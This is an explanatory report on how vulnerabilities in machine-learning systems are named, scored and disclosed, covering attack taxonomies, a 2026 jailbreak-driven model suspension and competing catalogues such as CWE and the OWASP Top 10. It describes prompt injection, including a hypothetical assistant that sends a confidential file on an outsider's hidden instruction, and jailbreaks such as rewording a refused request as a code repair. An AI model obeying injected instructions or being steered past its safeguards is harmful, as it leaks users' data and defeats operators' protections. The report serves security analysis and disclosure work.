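# Naming and measuring the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems to cyber-attack

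## What is a vulnerability in a machine-learning system?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a condition in a particular system that lets someone violate its security policy, the rules about who may see, change or do what. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of the field's shared catalogues, describes these policies as generally implicit in the code or in the programmers' assumptions.

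Machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, face recognisers and chatbots, are programs whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. They also have the ordinary faults of software. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) mentions memory errors in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The usual systems for tracking software flaws handle these errors without trouble. But trained models also have vulnerabilities that come from their learned behaviour, and the field has no settled names or measurements for those.

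### Terms from ordinary software security

A weakness is a type of mistake or property that can cause vulnerabilities in many systems. One example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. If a particular version of a web server makes that mistake, and an attacker can benefit from it, the server has a vulnerability. Each machine running that version has an instance of the same vulnerability. An exploit is the input, code or procedure an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability.

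Four institutions keep this vocabulary in order for ordinary software:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the programme that gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788 for a flaw in the Apache web server.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of weakness, mostly coding and design mistakes, though it has some entries for machine learning.
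- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to give a software vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10.
- The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs, adds scores and classifications to CVE records.

Severity is how bad a particular finding is. Susceptibility is how easily or how often a whole system gives way to a stated class of attacks. This second concept is hard to do without for trained models, but less useful for ordinary servers, because an exploit against an unpatched server mostly either works or doesn't.

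Any statement about susceptibility depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The term causes some confusion because, as Spring and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers and security staff arrive at threat models differently. Researchers declare one, often as a mathematical limit ("the attacker may change each pixel by at most this much"), while security staff investigate what real attackers can do or have done. The researchers' limits make analysis possible but can be implausible. Someone with permission to write to a file can usually rewrite all of it, so it is odd to assume they will make only tiny changes.

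A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs.

### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, to make it produce wrong output, or to get restricted information out of it. Attackers of generative systems may also want to get past the limits that the owner has placed on how the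 system is used.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, creating an "adversarial example" that causes a trained model to give a wrong output. Researchers have caused image classifiers to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them; a stop sign, for example, can be classified as a speed limit sign. Much of the research uses heavy computation to find such inputs, but real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

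Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or changes training data, or tampers with the model directly. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which continually learned from new mail, so that later malicious messages would get through.

Privacy attacks recover information about the training data from the trained model. In membership inference, for example, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals that the person has the disease.

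Model extraction targets the model rather than the people in its training data. A competitor might send many queries to a paid image-labelling service and use the answers to build a model that behaves similarly. NIST's taxonomy also classes this as a privacy attack, because the model's design and parameters are confidential. Extraction is often a step towards further attacks, since an attacker with a good copy can prepare white-box attacks on it at leisure.

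A jailbreak is an attack in which the user prompts a model in a way that gets past the safeguards its developer built. For example, a user asks a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, and the chatbot, in that role, gives an answer it would otherwise have refused.

In a prompt injection, an attacker, normally a third party, hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is often the victim. Researchers have shown that a message can lead a model inside an e-mail program to forward other messages to an attacker's inbox. NIST's full term for this kind of attack is *indirect* prompt injection; in the *direct* form, the user types the overriding instructions. Prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap in practice, since a hidden instruction may use the same wording tricks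 as a jailbreak.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

A programmer can usually fix a buffer overflow by adding a few lines of code that check the length of the input. The misread stop sign has no such fix, because the code that runs the network does what its programmers intended, and the error is spread across a very large collection of numbers that training produced. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, trace such flaws to the training data, the model's architecture or the learning algorithm. They argue that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit these flaws badly because those systems were designed for static flaws in code.

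That blurs the distinction security staff make between a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. The best-tested defence against evasion is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. It changes the model itself, as a fix would, but it only makes attacks harder, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

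Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Developers of language models have tried marking untrusted text, filtering out instructions, and training models to give some sources priority over others. These measures help, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that they do not protect fully against every technique, and suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

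An attack's success also becomes a matter of probability. Every classifier makes some mistakes without an attacker involved, so one wrong label cannot by itself count as a breach of security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy might instead be an acceptable error rate. Suppose a firm accepts a malware detector that misses one malicious file in a hundred. An attacker who can produce files that the detector misses at will has violated that policy, even though its error rate on ordinary traffic hasn't changed. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about. Generative models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same hostile text may also fail once and work the next time.

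Many trained models also tend to share the same flaws. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a vulnerability note that listed no vendors. It covered every neural-network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Take a trained network *f* and an input *x* to which it gives the label *y*. According to the note, an attacker can find another input *x′*, within some small distance ε of *x*, to which *f* gives a different label of the attacker's choosing. This can't be true for every ε, because a small enough change will normally leave the label the same, but the necessary change is often too small for a person to notice. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, and estimated that known attacks take anywhere from seconds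 to weeks of ordinary computing time.

One attack may therefore work against many systems. An attacker can train a substitute model and find adversarial examples for it, which often work on the target model too. Text that jailbreaks a freely downloadable language model sometimes works on a commercial model whose internals are secret. Many firms build products on the same few large models, so a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it. However, models that share a weakness can still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed.

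What an attack achieves depends on the application around the model. The same misclassification could spoil a photo album or steer a car into the wrong lane. CERT/CC cites a March 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Spring and colleagues also argue that a system's surroundings partly determine whether it has a vulnerability at all. Image classifiers had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs before anyone used the classifiers in self-driving cars, just as buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. On this view, examining a model alone is not enough to determine its vulnerabilities.

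### An example: the mail assistant

A firm might give its staff an office assistant, built on a language model, that can read an employee's e-mail, open files in the employee's folders and send replies. Each morning the employee asks it to summarize the new messages. One day an outsider sends a message containing a paragraph meant for the model rather than the employee. It tells the model to find a certain confidential document and send it to the outsider's address. The assistant opens the file and sends it.

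Nobody stole a password, and the assistant had permission for each step. The firm plainly had a policy against sending confidential files to strangers, even if it never wrote one down, and the assistant's design let an outsider violate it. In this threat model, the attacker wants the document, knows the employee's address and roughly what the assistant does, and can send e-mail, but cannot see inside the model or reach the firm's files directly.

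The attack is called a prompt injection. It exploits a weakness in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from the text it is reading. The vulnerability is the presence of that weakness in this assistant, with these permissions. Two careful people could still disagree about what to blame. One might blame the model. The other might blame the decision to let an assistant that reads strangers' mail also send files to strangers, since removing that permission would stop this leak without changing the model. Naming the flaw helps them confirm that they are discussing the same one, but the name does not describe the damage.

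Severity is how bad the finding is. It depends on factors such as what the document contained, how much skill the attacker needed and whether the employee had to do anything unusual. Two leaks can differ in severity even if they come from the same flaw by the same route, as when one exposes a lunch menu and the other a payroll.

One successful message shows that an attack is possible, but not how susceptible the system is. If testers send 500 different hostile messages once each and the assistant leaks the document 10 times, the measured success rate is 2% for those messages and that threat model. Whether 2% is reassuring depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts or queries, or the amount of time or money, available to the attacker. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 −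 (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, an attacker who sends 50 messages has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent. The formula will underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from failures and overestimate it for one who keeps repeating an approach that the assistant resists.

The three answers can change separately. If the firm blocks the exact wording of the first message, it fixes that finding but leaves the assistant about as susceptible as before. If it moves every sensitive file out of the assistant's reach, the next leak will be less severe, though hostile messages may succeed just as often. If it switches to a model on which hostile messages succeed half as often, the flaw still has the same name, and a payroll leak would be just as damaging.

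## Why does it matter whether everyone uses the same words?

In June 2026, the US government's response to a reported jailbreak took one of the world's most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks. Officials, the developer and an outside expert gave incompatible accounts of how serious the jailbreak was, and had no common scale for comparing those accounts.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

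The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

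Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that on Friday afternoon the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in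 wide public use.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks over 99% of uses of the technique Amazon found, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

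### What each side said about the finding

Much of the public information about Amazon's research comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

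David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

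Anthropic called the finding narrow and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as few, minor and already known. Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, since repairing code and testing the repairs is ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at such tasks. The signatories were supporting a general point about AI models, however, and by Moussouris's account had not read Amazon's paper.

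### What a shared severity scale could have settled

One dispute was about whether this was a jailbreak. It was in the usual sense of the word, because Fable 5 refused a request and then revealed much the same information when the request was reworded. But a jailbreak in this sense isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique only bypassed blocks in that margin. Moussouris could agree that it was a jailbreak and still argue that the safeguard should never have blocked such a request.

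The larger quarrel was about capability gain, which is what a successful attack gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. People can test this by giving the same code to other models. When Anthropic did, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but CyberScoop also judged, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. If both sides had agreed in advance which models to compare and that severity depends on capability gain, the government could have asked for this test before it sent the letter.

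The descriptions "narrow" and "full hacking abilities" cannot both be right. Testers could similarly have settled how broad the jailbreak was by trying it on a range of offensive tasks and counting how many it unlocked.

Anthropic wrote that developers have no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when to act. It has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

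### What it could not have settled

Some officials may have been worried about susceptibility rather than severity. A harmless leak can still be evidence that a safeguard will fail to stop something worse, and CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks were imminent. An official also told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. Officials could consistently believe that Amazon's finding was minor and that a better jailbreak of this model would be a disaster. A severity score for the first finding does not measure how likely the second is. Anthropic's main evidence on that point was reassuring but was not a measured rate: testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful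 behaviour.

The order's stated ground was different again, and concerned how far the models might spread and to whom, which is a separate matter from how bad one jailbreak is. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

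The parties also disagreed about what people had said on the telephone, a dispute that shared definitions cannot resolve. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details.

Another question is how much risk to accept and who should bear the consequences. Anthropic argued that government recalls of models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers. Moussouris argued that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. The new classifier's extra false alarms are some evidence for her view. A severity score based only on what attackers gain would leave out this harm to defence.

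### Who needs common words

Attacks often carry over between models, so a responsible researcher who finds a flaw might want to alert a dozen organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Filling in their forms could take a day or more, because the organisations ask for different information and sort harms into incompatible categories. If they used the same fields and categories, the researcher could write the report once.

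A developer who receives flaw reports must recognise when two reports describe the same flaw and judge which flaws are worse in order to decide what to fix first. The number of complaints is a poor guide. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Thousands of missed e-mails may need only routine retraining, while a single report of an easy way to evade the filter may require a change to how the system works.

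A buyer of ordinary software can look up a CVE in the National Vulnerability Database and see, in a standard format, which products it affects. This is harder for a buyer of AI because most consumer models run on the vendor's servers. Cattell and colleagues note that customers often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Published ratings don't help much in choosing between products either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Even if the grades had differed, a buyer could not have used them to tell which company's assistant was less likely to leak a file.

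Regulators need terms they can write into rules, so that companies know beforehand what will get a product withdrawn and what will get it reinstated. The company received the Fable 5 order in a private letter. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to publish guidance on what threat it was addressing, what steps would remove that threat, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

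Anyone counting incidents over time has to decide what counts as one. Amazon's finding is a jailbreak by Anthropic's account but not by Moussouris's, so the year's total depends on whose definition is used. If the same attack works on five companies' models, it could count as one flaw or five. Existing collections don't help much, since the AI Incident Database gathers news stories and the AI Vulnerability Database assesses open-source models. A rise in the AI Incident Database's count could simply mean that journalists have become more interested. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* that Nvidia and the Alliance have drafted a shared framework for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

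### How reporting works now

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 46 (about 17%) acknowledged AI vulnerabilities and encouraged people to report them, and some of those offered a separate channel for AI problems but no reward. Most commonly, vendors kept an existing security policy that did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Others explicitly excluded AI vulnerabilities or had published no policy.

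Disclosure works no better for jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both discovered jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among leading developers, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to gain admission to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements have no end date, and it is unclear whether they let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

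SpaceXAI directs reports of model problems to an e-mail address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience with one company, and it does not show that nobody read the message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains the lack of a further response, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

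Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the severity of vulnerability reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, so one company's most serious category may be a low priority at another. Developers who advertise how well their models resist attack also have a reason to grade reports as less severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and, where possible, allow appeals to an independent expert. Eventually, they want an independent clearing house to grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish statistics, based on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

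Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and that the product forms leave no room to describe the method of attack.

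Anthropic opened a much freer channel for reporting jailbreaks after the Fable 5 affair. Anyone can submit a jailbreak that gets hacking help from Fable 5, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may also report it to other vendors and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk, which is consistent with the new channel opening after the affair.

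Cattell and colleagues had proposed a broader system, called coordinated flaw disclosure, two years earlier. Each vendor would publish a document stating its system's purpose and known problems. A reporter would submit sample inputs and outputs that seem to contradict this document, and software would check that the problem exists. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data, which matters when the vendor claims that the samples are unrepresentative and nobody else can check.

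Longpre and others developed the idea further in 2025. According to Zhu and colleagues, the group tried coordinated disclosure with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and then described the infrastructure and practices that outside reporters need. This work led to a free tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026. The paper that introduces it, *FLARE-AI* (2026), draws on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations.

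Reporters enter six pieces of information, plus up to 30 further fields where relevant, and the tool produces one machine-readable report for every organisation concerned. They don't have to decide whether they have found a vulnerability or an incident. Reports can go to CERT/CC, where experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected developers if they see a need, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. At its release the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so there was little evidence yet on whether it gets flaws fixed.

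### The case against settling the terms early

A badly chosen term has already caused harm in computer security. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries coordinate export controls on arms and related technology, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the text, writes that the wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. It took years to win exemptions for defenders.

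Severity terms for AI could also go out of date quickly. If a jailbreak's severity depends on capability gain, it falls as other models catch up, and Moussouris expected many models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. A rule written around today's most dangerous jailbreak might soon restrict something that any free model can do.

The history of ordinary software offers some support for waiting. CVE began in 1999, but CWE and CVSS became formal standards only in the mid-2000s, and CWE grew by absorbing several independent projects, according to Cattell and colleagues. They take this as a sign that AI can reach a common classification too. The history also suggests agreeing first on how to identify and describe individual flaws, then settling the categories and scores after collecting many examples. The case against early standards therefore applies much less to a common reporting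 form than to a fixed severity scale.

It also matters who writes the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft severity scale, but they want a standard that no single vendor controls. Anthropic's published draft classes a jailbreak with no capability gain as informational, and Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by citing a lack of capability gain. The criterion is sensible, but outsiders have good reason to check how a company applies it to its own products.

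Another objection is that a vocabulary built for security will lead people to overlook other harms. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Suppose an independent auditor certifies a hiring model as unbiased, and someone later finds that it discriminates against a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know, and the vendor needs to fix the model, but because no attacker has broken in, there may be nowhere to report the problem.

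Cattell and colleagues use the word "flaw" for this reason. They define it as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, whether or not an attacker is involved. This definition covers the hiring model, but it also makes the vendor's own description the standard. A vendor could declare that its model has no protections and that prompt injection is therefore out of scope, while a competitor that promised more would have more flaws counted against it. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by extending a model's scope to cover any use that becomes common. Even so, comparing vendors' flaw counts would partly measure how much each vendor had promised.

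## Which shared vocabularies exist, and where do they disagree?

Security staff have at least five shared vocabularies for flaws in machine-learning systems, and they mostly sort different things. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks. MITRE's ATLAS sorts the steps an attacker takes, and its CWE sorts the underlying mistakes. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of risks. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects reports of particular failures.

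Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in purpose, because the same incident can be described by the attack, the weakness it exploited or the harm it caused. Some of the disagreement is real, though, especially over prompt injection, for which CWE alone has competing entries.

### Attacks and attackers: NIST and ATLAS

The current NIST edition, which Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, describes an attack by several features, including the kind of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. The spam sent to corrupt Gmail's filter was an attack on a predictive system during training, by people who wanted wrong outputs and could not see inside the model. The attack using stickers on a stop sign has the same goal but happens after training.

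A full description under a scheme like this needs a value for each dimension. This suits researchers, who have to state a threat model anyway. It is less useful to an engineer who has to fix a system, because the label "evasion attack" applies whether the developers trained the model on too little data or forgot to check its inputs.

MITRE began ATLAS in 2020, under a different name, with Microsoft and other partners. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of what real intruders do in ordinary networks. A tactic in ATLAS is what the attacker wants from one step, such as getting access or carrying data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also has case studies, which describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques.

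An attack that NIST treats as one item can therefore become a chain of four or five steps in ATLAS. This helps defenders, who may be able to interrupt the chain at several points, but it makes counting harder because two analysts can reasonably divide the same attack into different numbers of steps.

### Mistakes: the AI entries in CWE

CWE is a much bigger catalogue. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses among its 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Very little of it is about machine learning. In April 2026 MITRE collected the relevant weaknesses in "view" 1448, a subset of the catalogue. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17. Four are specific to AI, and the other thirteen are ordinary software mistakes that often turn up in AI products, such as path traversal, in which an outsider's input makes a program open a file outside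 the folder it should stay in.

**CWE-1039**, from 2018, is the oldest. It covers products that use machine learning to recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs and do not properly handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. The stop sign fits this definition well. But MITRE's *CWE-1039* also gives the example of jailbreaking a chatbot with elaborate prompts, and equates this with prompt injection. A chatbot that answers a forbidden question hasn't necessarily mistaken one concept for another. The entry also lists membership inference among the ways the weakness can expose data, although that attack doesn't require the model to misclassify anything.

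People labelling real vulnerabilities have stretched the entry further, leaving it of little use for tracking adversarial examples. *CWE-1039*, a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, listed only three CVE records under the entry by mid-2026. One concerned a way to spoof Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in. Another concerned a chatbot in a product called Aidex, which a logged-in user could misuse to list other people's credentials. The third concerned Cisco security products that failed to inspect some specially crafted file transfers. Its summary attributes the flaw to the way a module handles FTP and does not mention machine learning.

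**CWE-1426** covers products that use a generative model but don't adequately check its output against their own policies. In one real case, an interface for ChatGPT displayed the model's output without making it safe, so hostile scripts could run in the user's browser. MITRE's AI working group wrote the entry in mid-2024 and decided to publish quickly and improve it later. The April 2025 version of *CWE-1426* discouraged analysts from assigning the entry to real vulnerabilities, partly because people often misread it. For most cases of prompt injection, it directed them to CWE-77 (command injection), an older entry about programs that build commands out of untrusted input.

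**CWE-1427** is the entry for prompt injection, and is a more specific type of CWE-77. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's directives. According to the guidance reproduced in *CWE-1427*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a different entry might be needed for jailbreaks, and for prompts that include third-party material the product should not have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. The guidance does not name that other entry. CWE-1427 therefore fits best when the user types the hostile instructions, and may not cover cases like the mail assistant's, in which the user is the victim.

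CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities with this label in early December 2026. One of them is in IBM i, an operating system, and lets a user run code with administrator rights because the system calls a library without specifying where to find it. This vulnerability doesn't involve a language model, and the label is probably a typing error for CWE-427, which differs by one digit and covers programs that look for libraries in places an attacker can control. Another record, for the Amazon coding tool Kiro Web, has labels for both prompt injection and operating-system command injection. According to its description, the attack depends on the tool running certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, a condition that a weakness label cannot express.

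**CWE-1434**, added in September 2025, covers unsafe settings for running a generative model. MITRE's *CWE-1434* gives the example of a coding assistant whose "temperature", which controls how random its choices are, has been raised from 1 to 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. This makes the assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts an invented name can publish a malicious package under it. MITRE knew of no clear example among CVE records when it published the entry, and suggests that reports may focus on the damage rather than the setting that caused it. The description is a bit muddled, since it attributes effects on learning rate and training to settings that apply only after training.

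None of the four is about poisoned training data or model extraction. Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses to the catalogue, but MITRE's list of changes shows none to the membership of the AI-specific group. Entries outside the group cover some of what it omits. For example, CWE-502, which covers unpacking untrusted data, applies to a model file that runs hostile code when a program loads it.

According to MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit, because research has concentrated on attacks. The word "poisoning", for example, describes what the attacker does. The developer's mistake might have been to download training data without checking it for tampering, or to let anonymous users retrain a filter through their feedback, and those would be separate weaknesses.

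MITRE's grouping 1446 holds the four AI-specific weaknesses and grouping 1447 is supposed to hold the general ones, but *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* repeats three of the four. Analysts may not label a vulnerability with 1446, 1447 or 1448, because these are only aids to browsing. MITRE renamed "categories" as "groupings" in version 5.0 so that people would not confuse them with "classes", which are very abstract weaknesses. That version also lets MITRE record overlaps between two entries, which MITRE describes as uncommon. CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 look like good candidates for being recorded as overlapping.

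### Does AI need categories of its own?

MITRE partly disagrees with Fazelnia and colleagues, who say CWE is a poor fit for flaws that a model learns. CWE defines most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, and MITRE thinks the source of that behaviour, whether code, configuration or training data, matters less than AI researchers believe. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities have causes found in most kinds of software.

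MITRE seems right about the reports, but they are weaker evidence about the flaws themselves, because public vulnerability databases were built to record software mistakes. If a poisoned dataset rarely leads to an entry in one of them, the shortage of entries doesn't show whether poisoning deserves a category. CWE's breadth also has a drawback. An engineer who learns that a product has CWE-77 will probably look for the usual repair, separating commands from data, which isn't dependable inside a language model.

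Cattell and colleagues complained instead that security vocabularies exclude failures without an attacker, such as a biased hiring model. AVID comes closest to addressing this complaint. It collects reports about particular models and datasets and files them under security, ethics or performance, so it could include the hiring model. As a result, a total taken across AVID mixes attacks with failures that nobody caused on purpose.

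### Risks in rank order: the OWASP Top 10

OWASP (2026) published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The list is meant to help developers and security staff decide what to work on first. The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which sells security-testing tools. The last column tentatively classifies what each label names.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What the label mostly names |
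|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | A consequence |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | A weakness |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A source of flaws |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | A consequence |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A consequence |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | A consequence |
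| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Weaknesses in one component |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | A weakness |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task needs. Unbounded consumption means letting attackers run up large computing bills at little cost to themselves. Hidden context is whatever an application gives the model but doesn't show the user, including the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools.

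A list that mixes attacks, weaknesses and consequences is reasonable for raising awareness, because developers benefit from considering all three. It is poorly suited to classifying incidents, because an attack exploits a weakness to produce a consequence, so a single incident can fit all three categories.

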